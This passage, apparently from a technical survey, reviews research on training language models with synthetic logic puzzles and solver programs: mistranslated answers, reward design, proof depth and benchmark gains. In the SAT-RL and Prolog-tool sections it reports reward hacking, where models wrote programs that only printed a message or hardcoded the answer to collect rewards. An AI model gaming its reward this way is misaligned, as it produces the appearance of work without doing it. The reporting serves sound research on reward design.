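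Other experiments had similar results. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after training on a smaller model's correct solutions and 50.3% after training on its incorrect ones. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports no significant difference between training on correct solutions alone and training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, and its developers decided not to filter by correctness. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), solutions from a stronger model can be better training material than human-written solutions, even when the model's final answers are wrong.

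*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) is a warning against generalising from these results. Models fine-tuned from GPT-4o on data in which just 10% of examples were incorrect did much worse than the original in technical performance and safety. GPT-4o was already nearly perfect on the tasks tested, so fine-tuning could improve it little, while the errors could only make it worse.

Mistranslated puzzles produce a different kind of wrong example from the maths experiments, where a model tried to solve the stated problem and made a mistake. If a program reverses the first clue in the race puzzle, "Ann finished before Bo", the stored answer becomes Ann. A developer who keeps only solutions that match the stored answer will then discard every correct one and keep those that misread the clue.

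Translators also repeat their mistakes. In an experiment described earlier, Qwen3-1.7B dropped the "but not both" in 31% of its translations of ProverQA problems. A model trained on solutions that match such translations would see the same misreading repeatedly and might well learn it. It would be less likely to learn scattered arithmetic mistakes.

### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Wrong answers should do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the score usually depends only on the final answer, but some early experiments suggested otherwise. In one, a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of a model trained on correct ones.

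Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the "wrong" answers in the data behind that result were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but written in an unexpected form. The researchers removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 maths problems with answers that really were wrong, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. They also trained models on English questions about databases, discussed below.

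| Training data | Share of wrong answers | Accuracy compared with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 10% | 1.5% lower |
| Maths problems | 100% | 9.8% lower |
| Database questions | 62% | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |

Accuracy on maths fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in training rose, with no safe level. When every answer was wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Wrong answers also shortened the model's reasoning. On problems from AIME, a US maths competition, responses shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. None of the five training algorithms tested, some designed to cope with unreliable rewards, made up the loss when half the answers were wrong.

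The wrong maths answers came from the same model before training, so it could easily reproduce them and received far more reward on them than on correct answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Something similar could happen with logic puzzles if the translator and the model in training are closely related. Both would tend to misread a clue in the same way, and training would reward the misreading.

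The database experiment is the closest analogue to training on mistranslated puzzles. Each question in the dataset comes with a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and running the query gives the answer. A query that misstates the question still runs, just like an unfaithful Prolog program. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions by hand, corrected 372 of the queries, and trained five large models on both the original and corrected versions. But people wrote the faulty queries, and a model's errors may be distributed differently.

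None of these experiments used logic puzzles with interpreter-derived answers, and no one seems to have published one that did. The formula given earlier suggests a translator faithful 80% of the time leaves 10% to 19% of the answers wrong. If puzzles behaved like the maths problems, the loss would be a few percent at most. The database result suggests the loss could be larger when the errors follow a pattern.

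### Rewarding the answer but not the translation

Other developers train a model to write the formalisation and leave the reasoning to a solver. Rewarding only the final answer then does little to encourage faithful translation.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models to use solvers such as Z3, and rewarded the translation into a solver program as well as the answer. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 1,260 synthetic problems from 16 families, such as the traveling salesman problem and placing queens on a chessboard. Each problem is to decide whether a solution exists, find one or count them. Each comes from a template that pairs the English text with a correct solver program, so the model learns to call a solver before reinforcement learning starts.

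For reinforcement learning they used 1,575 puzzles from SATBench, the collection in which GPT-4o worded randomly generated formulas as stories. The reward has four parts:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives its answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Answers correctly | 1 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0 |
| Answers wrongly | Slightly less than −1 |
| Runs a program without errors, using the solver assigned to the problem | 0.1 |
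| Writes a formula equivalent to the true one | 1 |

Because wrong answers are penalised, a random guess on a yes-or-no question earns slightly less than 0 on average, so answering "I don't know" is better than guessing. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This is easier than comparing two translations of an ordinary puzzle, because SATBench records which variable stands for which statement and the model receives that list.

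Sun and Meel then left out parts of the method one at a time. These are the results for the model with 9 billion parameters on 525 SATBench puzzles that it had not seen:

| Training | Correct answers | Formulas equivalent to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No reward for equivalent formulas | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| No supervised fine-tuning first | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| No assigned solver | 97.0% | 93.9% |

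Without the equivalence reward, the model gave a correct answer but no equivalent formula at least 10% of the time. Some of its programs only imported Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 reward for running without errors. In those cases, the model must have reasoned out the answer itself or guessed.

A formula can be equivalent without being a faithful translation. In one of the paper's examples, the model left out a clause and still earned the full reward, because the other clauses implied the missing one. The test is much weaker when a puzzle has no solution, since all formulas without a solution are equivalent. The earlier puzzle about three musicians has no solution, so the formula "Bob performs in jazz and Bob does not perform in jazz" would earn the full reward. The 94.0% may therefore overstate how often the model translated faithfully.

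Sun and Meel also tested the model on other problems. They compared it with a model trained by a method called ReTool, which rewarded only the format, the answer and running code without errors:

| Test | Before training | ReTool | SAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATBench | 14.1% | 83.5% | 97.2% |
| Enigmata, all 1,901 puzzles | 33.9% | 47.9% | 59.9% |
| Enigmata, logic puzzles only | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
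| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | not reported | 88.3% |

The first column makes the gains look larger than they are. On SATBench, fewer than 20% of the original model's responses contained an answer that the marking program could read, so much of the early improvement came from learning the answer format. The same problem may have lowered its Enigmata score. ReTool is a fairer comparison, and against it SAT-RL gained 12 points on Enigmata overall but nothing on the logic puzzles. Some of Enigmata was also familiar to the model, because the synthetic problems included Sudoku and magic squares. The AIME gain is four more correct attempts out of 240.

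The equivalence reward needs a correct formula to compare with. Program-first data such as SATBench includes one for every puzzle, but puzzles collected from the web don't come with one, so developers of puzzle-first data have to look for other signs that a program actually solves the puzzle.

*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* describes one such attempt, with a 3-billion-parameter model and school maths problems. Under the simplest reward, the best version got 89.87% of the answers right, but only 1.60% of its programs had the expected structure. To count, a program needed at least one rule or fact of its own besides the final `solve` rule, and at least one arithmetic constraint. The model usually worked out the answer in English and then wrote it into the program. For a problem about how many cakes a baker has left to make, the whole calculation in Prolog was this:

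```
solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

A more elaborate reward added points for structure and cut the structure score to a fifth if `solve` simply stated a number instead of computing it. With the same prompt, the share of programs with the expected structure rose to 89.60%, and accuracy fell to 83.73%. Both figures allow up to 20 attempts per problem, stopping when a program prints a number. On a single attempt, accuracy fell much further, from 85.33% to 64.27%.

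The structure score measures a program's form, not its meaning. A different prompt, which required a named fact for every number in the problem, produced the expected structure in 94.67% of programs even under the simplest reward. But 31% of the answers were wrong, mostly because the programs' reasoning was wrong.

Training a translator to produce statements that can be proved has a similar side effect. *FaithformBench* (2026) tested translators on mathematical reasoning with and without errors. The systems that best preserved correct steps were also the most likely to silently fix wrong ones. A translator like this would be a poor choice for checking a student's proof, because it could hide the mistakes the check is meant to find.

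### Learning the interpreter's conventions

A model can learn something false about ordinary language from a label that is correct under the interpreter's rules. The closed-world assumption is the best-documented example.

Juran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to label conclusions as following from the premises, contradicting them or neither. Some of their training examples described one or more imaginary worlds, listed every fact about each, and asked whether a statement was true in one of them. Anything missing from the list was false. The researchers then tested the model on FOLIO, where a missing fact usually means that the answer is unknown. The table shows how it handled the FOLIO conclusions whose correct label was "unknown":

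| Training examples | Answered "unknown" | Answered "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, no complete worlds | 24% | 25% |
| 3,000, some with complete worlds | 12% | 33% |
| 9,000, some with complete worlds | 14% | 38% |
| 9,000, with some facts hidden from the worlds | 32% | 26% |

The model had carried the closed-world reading over to texts that don't support it. Its average score on FOLIO still rose from 46% to 48%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

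To repair this, Juran and colleagues hid each fact with a probability of 30%. Hiding facts made some statements undecidable, so their correct label was "unknown". The change undid the damage and kept most of the other gains. The model also learned to take into account whether a problem's list of facts was described as complete. On 300 pairs of problems that differed only in the sentence about completeness, the repaired model correctly changed or kept its answer in about four out of five pairs, while the other models performed at chance.

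The repair was only partial. The model still missed two thirds of the "unknown" conclusions in FOLIO, and it often kept the label "follows" after the researchers removed a premise the conclusion needed. The model was trained to output a label without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may be less affected.

A dataset that stores Prolog's `false` as "no" could have the same effect, although these examples did not come from Prolog. A model trained on many such answers could learn to answer "no" whenever a text leaves something open. Stating the convention in each problem and mixing in problems with open questions should reduce the risk.

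### Training on the formal version itself

A developer can avoid false answers by training on the formal problem instead of the English one. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, was trained this way. According to DeepMind's July 2024 announcement, a version of its Gemini model translated a large collection of maths problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and learned from each proof that Lean accepted.

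This design supports the common defence of unchecked translations that a mistranslated problem is still a valid problem. Suppose a translator reverses the first clue of the race and asks for a proof that Cy was second. The only order that fits the clues is now Bo, Ann, Cy, so the statement is false. The system can disprove it, Lean will accept the disproof, and the reward will be correct. ProtoReasoning relies on the same principle when its model predicts the output of a Prolog program.

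The defence works as long as the model reads only the formal version and a program checks its work against that version. Bad translations can still waste effort. A translation that reduces a problem to "4 = 4" offers no practice, and when the premises contradict each other, a model is rewarded for finding the contradiction instead of solving the problem. He and colleagues keep only programs that a model solves on some attempts but not all, which removes many trivial cases.

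The defence fails when the training example includes English, as when a developer attaches the derived answer to the original puzzle. It also fails for data that teaches a model to translate, because the model is trained to imitate the faulty translation itself. *KELPS* (2025), a system that translates mathematics into several formal languages, used a language model to screen its training pairs. Some mismatched pairs got through, and preliminary experiments showed that such pairs can mislead the trained model.

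A model trained only on formal problems still needs someone to translate the problems people want solved. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for DeepMind's AlphaProof. Although mistranslated problems did little harm in training, a mistranslated competition problem would have led the system to prove the wrong theorem.

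## How far can difficulty be raised while answers stay correct?

A model learns little from puzzles it already solves every time. A developer with an interpreter can change such a puzzle and rerun the program to get the new answer.

### Changing the race

Suppose a developer adds a fourth runner, Di, to the race puzzle and gives no clue about Di. Four runners can finish in 24 orders, and three of them fit the two original clues:

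| Finishing order | Who was second? |
|---|---|
| Di, Ann, Cy, Bo | Ann |
| Ann, Cy, Di, Bo | Cy |
| Ann, Cy, Bo, Di | Cy |

The puzzle no longer has a single answer. The clue "Di finished last" leaves only the last order, so Cy is second, as before. The clue "Di finished first" also leaves one order, but Ann is second. A developer who edited the text and kept the old answer would be right with the first clue and wrong with the second. The interpreter returns the correct answer for both because it solves each edited program from scratch.

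Extra runners and clues don't always make a puzzle harder. The clue "Di finished last" lets a reader ignore Di and solve the original race. Adding "Cy was second" would give away the answer. Xiong and colleagues, who built PuzzleClone, warn that random conditions can do the same, as when a condition gives the product position that the question asks for.

Testing all 3,628,800 orders of ten runners is slow, but a faster program can place one runner at a time and abandon any partial order that breaks a clue. A program that runs out of time gives no answer, so a timeout produces a wrong answer only if the pipeline records it as "no solution".

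If the model in training reads English, the developer must also change the puzzle's text to match the new program.

### Harder variants in ProtoReasoning

He and colleagues had a language model make the changes. They told it to keep the core idea of each problem while making the problem more general or more complex, and gave three examples:

| Original problem | Harder variant |
|---|---|
| Choose numbers that add up to 30 | Choose items with a total value in a given range, without exceeding a weight limit |
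| Place eight queens on a chessboard | Place any number of queens, with some squares forbidden |
| Find the shortest path between cities | Plan delivery routes with time windows |

The instructions again rule out easily guessed questions and require the new program to have a solution. They weight creativity and complexity equally. Because a complex program is not necessarily hard for the model being trained, He and colleagues measured difficulty afterwards.

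They first fine-tuned a model on the problems. That model then attempted each problem ten times, and they sorted the problems by the number of correct attempts:

| Correct attempts out of ten | Category |
|---|---|
| 0 | Dropped |
| 1 to 3 | Challenging |
| 4 to 6 | Intermediate |
| 7 to 9 | Elementary |
| 10 | Dropped |

They trained an improved model on the remaining problems and used it for a final round of filtering. The whole process cut the 43,021 Prolog problems to 4,196, about one in ten.

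The model learns little from problems it always solves. Of the problems it never solves, some are probably broken, for example because the output is too long to reproduce or the program crashes partway. Others are sound but too hard for this model, and a stronger model could learn the most from them. Ten failed attempts don't show which kind a problem is, and He and colleagues do not report how many problems they dropped because the model failed every time.

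The filter also drops some problems that the model can occasionally solve. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all ten attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^10. That is 35% when *p* is 10%, and 60% when *p* is 5%. Rerunning every program would identify the ones that crash, and giving the rest to a stronger model would recover some of the hard problems. The categories go out of date as models improve, because they describe one model's success rate.

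### Difficulty set in advance

Developers can also build difficulty into the generator. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) created 19,000 tasks at 20 difficulty levels in *SLR*. In each task, the model reads descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and writes a Prolog rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". Prolog then applies the rule to every train. Any rule that sorts them all correctly gets full marks, even if it differs from the hidden rule the generator used.

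| Level | Cars per train | Properties and relations | Trains | Conditions in the hidden rule | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | about 10^3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1–2 | about 10^16 |
| 10 | 2–3 | 7 | 12 | 2–3 | about 10^55 |
| 15 | 4–6 | 9 | 22 | 4–5 | about 10^330 |
| 20 | 5–6 | 12 | 32 | 5 | about 10^919 |

Up to level 5, the eastbound and westbound trains differ almost only in the facts that matter to the hidden rule. From level 6 on, the trains are random. A language model also writes 30% of the rules, which adds features such as arithmetic and recursion (rules that refer to themselves).

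OpenAI's o3, the best model Helff and colleagues tested in 2025, solved 99% of the tasks at levels 1 to 5, 93% at levels 6 to 10, 74% at levels 11 to 15 and 45% at levels 16 to 20. Newer models would probably score higher. Almost everything in the table rises together, so a developer can't tell from these results which change made the tasks harder.

Xiong and colleagues gave each PuzzleClone puzzle a difficulty score, the average of four measures:

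- the number of unknown quantities
- the number of conditions
- the length of the text
- how large the puzzle's variable values are, such as the number of students

They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1. For example, if a race can have 3 to 10 runners, a race with 8 runners scores (8 − 3)/(10 − 3), or about 0.71, on the last measure. The scale is reversed for variables that make a puzzle easier as they grow. The 32% of puzzles that score above 0.5 count as hard.

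This score is a weak guide to difficulty. All 20 models that Xiong and colleagues tested did worse on the hard puzzles, but often not by much. o3 got 86.8% of the normal puzzles right and 82.0% of the hard ones. They give two reasons. More conditions can make a puzzle easier by narrowing the possibilities, and some variables make a puzzle harder only up to a point. For example, one of their puzzles involves selecting students from a group. There are ten ways to choose either one or nine students out of ten, but 252 ways to choose five.

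### Hard puzzles without solutions

PuzzleClone had few hard puzzles because randomly drawn conditions often conflict, and conflicts quickly become more likely as puzzles grow. Suppose a generator writes a clue for every pair of runners and decides at random which of the two finished ahead. With three runners, the clues are consistent 75% of the time. With five runners, the figure is 12%, and with ten, about one in ten million.

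For most types of puzzle, Xiong and colleagues recommend choosing the solution first and then writing conditions that fit it. For a puzzle about the finishing order of a race, the generator would pick an order and draw only clues that are true of it, so no two clues can conflict. The solver then only has to check that no other order fits the clues.

The solver also limits difficulty. Xiong and colleagues chose only seed puzzles that a solver could handle in reasonable time and memory, and Z3 restricted them to linear problems when a puzzle asked for the best solution rather than just any solution. Generators that build the proof first, such as FLD, avoid this limit. They can build a proof of any length, but the problem may also have shorter proofs.

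### Planted depth and required depth

A problem's planted depth is the number of steps in the proof the generator built. Its required depth is the number of steps that appear in every possible proof. Juran and colleagues test whether a step is required by forbidding it and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

Their example has six premises: *a* is true, if *a* then *b*, if *b* then *c*, if *c* then *d*, if *d* then *e*, and if *e* then *f*. The conclusion is *f*. The generator plants five steps, each of which applies one "if" statement. A reasoner who may also merge two "if" statements into one has other options:

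| Step | Planted proof | A proof that merges first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and "if *a* then *b*" give *b* | "if *a* then *b*" and "if *b* then *c*" give "if *a* then *c*" |
| 2 | *b* and "if *b* then *c*" give *c* | Adding "if *c* then *d*" gives "if *a* then *d*" |
| 3 | *c* and "if *c* then *d*" give *d* | Adding "if *d* then *e*" gives "if *a* then *e*" |
| 4 | *d* and "if *d* then *e*" give *e* | Adding "if *e* then *f*" gives "if *a* then *f*" |
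| 5 | *e* and "if *e* then *f*" give *f* | *a* and "if *a* then *f*" give *f* |

The two proofs have no step in common, so no step is required. The planted depth is five and the required depth is zero.

There are 42 proofs of this kind with no wasted steps. Each step joins two neighbouring items in a row of six, so the number of proofs is the number of ways to join the whole row. A row of one or two items can be joined in one way, three items in 2 ways, four in 5 and five in 14. The last step joins a left part to a right part, which can have 1 and 5 items, 2 and 4, 3 and 3, 4 and 2, or 5 and 1. Multiplying the number of ways to join the two parts in each case and adding the results gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42.

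All 42 proofs take five steps and use every premise, so the problem still takes work. A required depth of zero means only that no particular step is necessary, which is also true of a problem with two unrelated ten-step proofs. Juran and colleagues therefore also report the size of the smallest proof.

Required depth also depends on the allowed rules of inference. Without merging, only the planted proof remains, and all five of its steps are required. A reasoner that knows more rules may be able to avoid a required step, but avoidable steps stay avoidable. Nobody can list the rules a language model uses, so required depth is an imperfect measure of what a model has to do.

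### How deep existing datasets are

In November 2026, Juran and colleagues published an audit of eight datasets. The averages for three of them are:

| Dataset | Stated depth | Smallest proof | Required steps | Problems with no required step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 40% |
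| ZebraLogic, single cells | not stated | at most 3.5 | 0.8 | 71% |

ProofWriter's stated depth is accurate, at least under the audit's rules, but FLD×2 problems of depth 5 require only about 2.1 particular steps. Part of the difference arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a step and the audit does not. Without those steps, the stated depth of 5 falls to 4.35 on average. The 2.1 figure also excludes the 35% of depth-5 problems whose answers the audit's rules could not derive, for example because the proof starts from a temporary assumption.

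ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles, in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house. Filling in the whole grid requires every clue, but most single entries, or cells, can be deduced in several ways, usually from the same clues. A model can therefore get a cell right while ignoring most of the interactions between clues that the puzzle's designer intended.

Each ProverQA problem comes with a chain of reasoning that cites certain premises. Juran and colleagues found that fewer premises than the chain cites were enough for 8% of the problems labeled easy, 30% of those labeled medium and 54% of those labeled hard, so the labels overstate difficulty most often in the hard group.

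Even an accurate depth label leaves out some of what makes a problem hard. Blocksworld is a set of planning problems about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems with the names changed, and the audit confirmed that the two have identical structure. Models released before OpenAI's o1 (2024) solved up to 62.6% of the original problems but under 5% of the renamed ones.

### Building problems without shortcuts

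Generating many problems and keeping only those that need every planted step is a poor way to get long proofs of known required depth. When Juran and colleagues generated problems with 30 planted steps, every step was required in only 5% to 15% of them, depending on the logic.

They therefore wrote a generator that avoids shortcuts while it builds the proof. It works in five stages:

1. It starts from the conclusion and works backwards, choosing the inference that leads to each statement.
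2. It consults a list of known shortcut patterns and rejects any choice that would complete one. For example, it never uses the result of one "if" step as the starting fact of the next when the rules allow merging.
3. It fills in fresh names and adds irrelevant statements.
4. A solver determines the answer, and the generator checks that every planned step is required.
5. If it finds a new shortcut, it adds the general pattern to the list and tries again.

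Each finished problem comes with a certificate, which records the proof and its required steps so that a separate program can check them. The generator succeeded on 99% to 100% of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps, taking about a third of a second or less per problem.

One of its problems asks whether Kenji is calm. The premises are that Nora is happy or Kenji is calm, that Jonas studies law, that Grace is busy if Tara drinks tea, and that Grace is not busy. A further premise is that if Jonas studies law, then Tara not drinking tea would mean that Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. The only proof has five steps:

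1. Grace is not busy, so Tara does not drink tea.
2. Jonas studies law, so if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.
3. Therefore Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.
4. Therefore Nora is not happy.
5. Nora is happy or Kenji is calm, so Kenji is calm.

The method limits variety because it can't produce problems with two equally good routes, such as a simple chain of "if" statements when the rules allow merging. The certificate covers the formulas but not the English wording.

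OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 89% of these problems right when they required one to three steps and 10% when they required 13 or more. It usually answered that the conclusion could not be determined and wrongly reported that a premise was missing from the text. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 95% of the longest problems right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got all of them, so even these problems are too easy to test some models from 2026.

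### Training on deeper problems

Juran and colleagues then tested whether required depth makes training data better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on two sets of problems with the same planted depth, 5.8 steps on average. Problems in one set required an average of 2.5 steps, while those in the other required all 5.8. As in their closed-world experiment, the model labeled each conclusion without reasoning first.

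At first, training on problems that required more steps seemed to improve results, by 11 percentage points on one test and 3 on two others. But a wording cue explained most of the gain. In the set with more required steps, conclusions that contradicted the premises contained a "not" much more often than conclusions that followed from them. The model could partly learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it saw a "not", which works on some tests. Juran and colleagues rebuilt both sets so that half the conclusions of each kind were negated. Over 14 training runs, they found no clear difference between the sets in how well the model told the two labels apart on any of eight tests.

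In another experiment, they varied the required depth more widely and tested the models on FLD×2, where every conclusion either follows from the premises or contradicts them:

| Required steps in the training problems | Correct | Answered "neither" | Correct when it chose one of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 62% | 2% | 64% |
| Equal shares of 1 to 3, 4 to 7, and 8 or more | 60% | 6% | 64% |
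| 8 or more | 32% | 53% | 68% |

The model trained only on deep problems withheld an answer about half the time. When it did answer, it was as accurate as the others. The size of the effect varied between training runs, and this model averaged 39% over five runs. Adding short problems prevented the collapse in all three families of small models tested.

The best training sets mixed several kinds of problem as well as several depths. Juran and colleagues combined nine types, including ordinary logic, modal logic (which deals with what is necessary or possible) and the descriptions of imaginary worlds mentioned in the previous section. They compared the mixture with the same number of problems generated in the style of FLD×2. The figures show how often the model preferred the right label when it had to choose between "follows" and "contradicts", so guessing would give 50%:

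| Test | FLD×2 style, 0.6B model | Mixture, 0.6B model | FLD×2 style, 8B model | Mixture, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | 59% | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| ModalBench (modal logic) | 58% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| ProverQA | 55% | 62% | 77% | 78% |
| FOLIO | 62% | 68% | 85% | 86% |
| ProofWriter | 94% | 86% | 87% | 83% |

ProofWriter is a poor test because answering "contradicts" whenever the conclusion contains a "not" scores 94.5%. The mixture scored higher on the other four tests, but only by about a point on two of them with the larger model. Most of the advantage came from combining problem types. When Juran and colleagues kept the proportions but replaced the certified proof problems with ordinary generated ones, accuracy did not change significantly on any test. A search for the best proportions gave deep problems in ordinary logic a weight of only 0.3%, compared with 12% for deep problems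 in modal logic.

Depth could matter more for a model that learns to reason at length before it answers.

### Depth and the richness of the logic

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (May 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on logic problems from their generator, ScaleLogic. The generator controls proof depth separately from the logic's expressive power, meaning the kinds of statement the rules may contain.

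Each problem lists facts and rules and offers four conclusions, one of which is provable. The generator works backwards from each conclusion to build a proof, using new predicates at every step so that the proofs don't overlap. It then breaks three of the proofs by deleting or negating one part of each. Z3 confirmed the answers to 1,000 sampled problems from every configuration.

Wang and colleagues measured the number of training steps, *T*, that a model needed to reach 90% accuracy at depth *D*. The results fitted a power law, *T* ∝ *D*^γ, where a larger exponent γ means that the cost rises faster with depth:

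| Statements allowed | γ | Effect of doubling the depth on training steps |
|---|---|---|
| "If ... then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times as many |
| Also "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times as many |
| Also "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times as many |
| Also "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times as many |
| Also "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times as many |

The same depth can therefore require very different amounts of training. With only "if ... then" rules, the model needed 80 training steps to master depth 96. With the full set of statements, it needed 98 steps to master depth 8, although the problems were about a quarter as long. Most of these figures come from single training runs over a limited range of depths, so the law may not hold for much deeper problems.

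The increase comes from the logic, not the extra words. Wang and colleagues added phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the simplest problems, changing the wording but not the reasoning. The exponent stayed about the same, at 0.98 with these phrases and 1.06 without them.

ScaleLogic's simplest problems are chains of "if" statements like the one with 42 proofs. No individual step in them is required either if a reasoner may merge rules. Deeper chains still took more training, which suggests that planted depth can matter even when each step can be avoided.

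The order of the problems also mattered. In the setting with "and", Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

| Training problems | γ |
|---|---|
| Start with easier problems and go deeper each time accuracy reaches 70% | 1.33 |
| All depths up to the target, in equal shares | 1.70 |
| Only the target depth | 2.36 |

In ScaleLogic, training only on the deepest problems was the least efficient option and gave the most variable results. This agrees with what Juran and colleagues found for fine-tuning, although their model failed by not giving answers, while the deep-only models in ScaleLogic were slow to start writing long chains of thought.

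The gains from training also carried over to problems deeper than any the model had seen, but only up to a point. With the full set of statements, models trained on depths up to 12 or 14 did no better than guessing on problems about three times as deep.

More expressive training problems also improved scores more on ordinary benchmarks. Before this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 49.4% on eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning. About 100 steps of training raised the average by 2.3 points when the problems used only "if ... then" rules, and by 6.3 points when they used the full set of statements. Scores levelled off at around 52% in the simpler settings, but reached 60.1% after 414 steps with the full set and were still rising.

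## How much do models improve after this training?

ScaleLogic's benchmark gains came from a single model with 4 billion parameters. Researchers have also published training results for six of the datasets described earlier, using models with 56 million to 150 billion parameters:

| Work | Starting model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (ProtoReasoning) | An in-house model with 150 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning on 6,620 problems added to 100,000 ordinary examples |
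| Xiong and colleagues (PuzzleClone) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning on 3,574 puzzles, or reinforcement learning on 74,354 |
| Liu and colleagues (SynLogic) | Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Reinforcement learning on about 16,000 or 33,000 puzzles |
| Helff and colleagues (SLR) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning on about 17,000 tasks |
| Jiang and colleagues (LogicPro) | Qwen2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning on 540,000 problems plus general data |
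| Lacombe and colleagues (Reasoning Core) | Models with 56 and 68 million parameters | Up to 0.5 billion tokens of symbolic data added to 0.5 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Scores in this section are percentages of correct answers unless the text gives another measure.

### From Prolog programs to puzzles in English

He et al. fine-tuned their baseline model on 100,000 examples of maths, code, creative writing and other tasks. For comparison, they added 4,196 Prolog problems and 2,424 planning problems to the same examples. The planning problems use PDDL, a language for describing actions and goals, and the model has to write a plan, fill in missing steps or put shuffled steps in order.

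| Test | Baseline | With the 6,620 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Enigmata-Eval (puzzles in English) | 37.3 | 42.0 |
| Nexus-Hard (calling software functions) | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| An in-house planning test | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 82.7 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 72.0 | 73.0 |

The Enigmata-Eval score leaves out four types of puzzle on which the baseline mostly struggled to follow the instructions. On the remaining puzzles, gains ranged from 0.3 points for sequential puzzles to 11 points for the group labeled "crypto".

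AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the model tried each one ten times, so a gain of one point is three more correct attempts out of 300. That could easily be chance. The four-point gain on MMLU is more surprising, because training on Prolog programs doesn't teach history or medicine. Perhaps the model learned to reason more carefully before choosing an answer, but the experiment does not test this.

It is also hard to tell which part of the new data helped. The model trained on the Prolog and planning problems together, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains of thought for both. The baseline received no extra reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a strong model rather than the programs. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because the starting model and two of the five tests belong to ByteDance. He and colleagues said they planned to repeat the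 experiment on open models.

In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues compared Prolog with English directly. They prepared 453 training examples from Enigmata-Eval in both languages and added either the Prolog or the English version to the ordinary examples. They then tested the models on the English versions of the training puzzles and on the rest of the benchmark. The category counts for the training puzzles add up to 330, so some puzzles presumably supplied more than one example.

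| Added training data | The 330 training puzzles, in English | The other 3,828 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| English puzzles | 58.1 | 45.0 |
| Prolog programs | 54.2 | 44.1 |
| Prolog programs, no chain of thought | 41.9 | 39.6 |

Training on Prolog helped with puzzles in English. On the 3,828 puzzles that neither model had seen in any form, the model trained on Prolog gained 5.6 points and the one trained on English gained 6.5. He et al. conclude that the two forms work about equally well, which supports their idea that different-looking problems share a pattern of reasoning.

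The results vary widely between puzzle groups, though. More than a third of the training puzzles were in the crypto group, and on new crypto puzzles the English-trained model scored 54.4 and the Prolog-trained model 44.4. On the 32 training puzzles in the logic group, the Prolog-trained model did slightly worse than the baseline, which He et al. attribute to the small number of puzzles. The 3,828 puzzles come from the same benchmark as the training puzzles, so many are new examples of familiar types.

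Without the chain of thought, the Prolog gain on the unseen puzzles fell from 5.6 points to 1.1. The reasoning text therefore matters a great deal, but this doesn't show that the programs matter, because no model was trained on the same amount of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about something unrelated, such as school maths.

### Familiar and unfamiliar types of puzzle

The largest improvements are on new puzzles of the types used in training. Reinforcement learning on PuzzleClone raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 14.5 to 66.0 on PuzzleClone's own test, whose puzzles are new but come from the same 86 seed designs as the training puzzles.

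| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleClone, normal puzzles | 16.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| PuzzleClone, hard puzzles | 12.1 | 48.0 | 61.0 |
| PC-SL-35K (other types of puzzle) | 9.6 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| SATBench | 51.6 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| BBEH-mini | 11.3 | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
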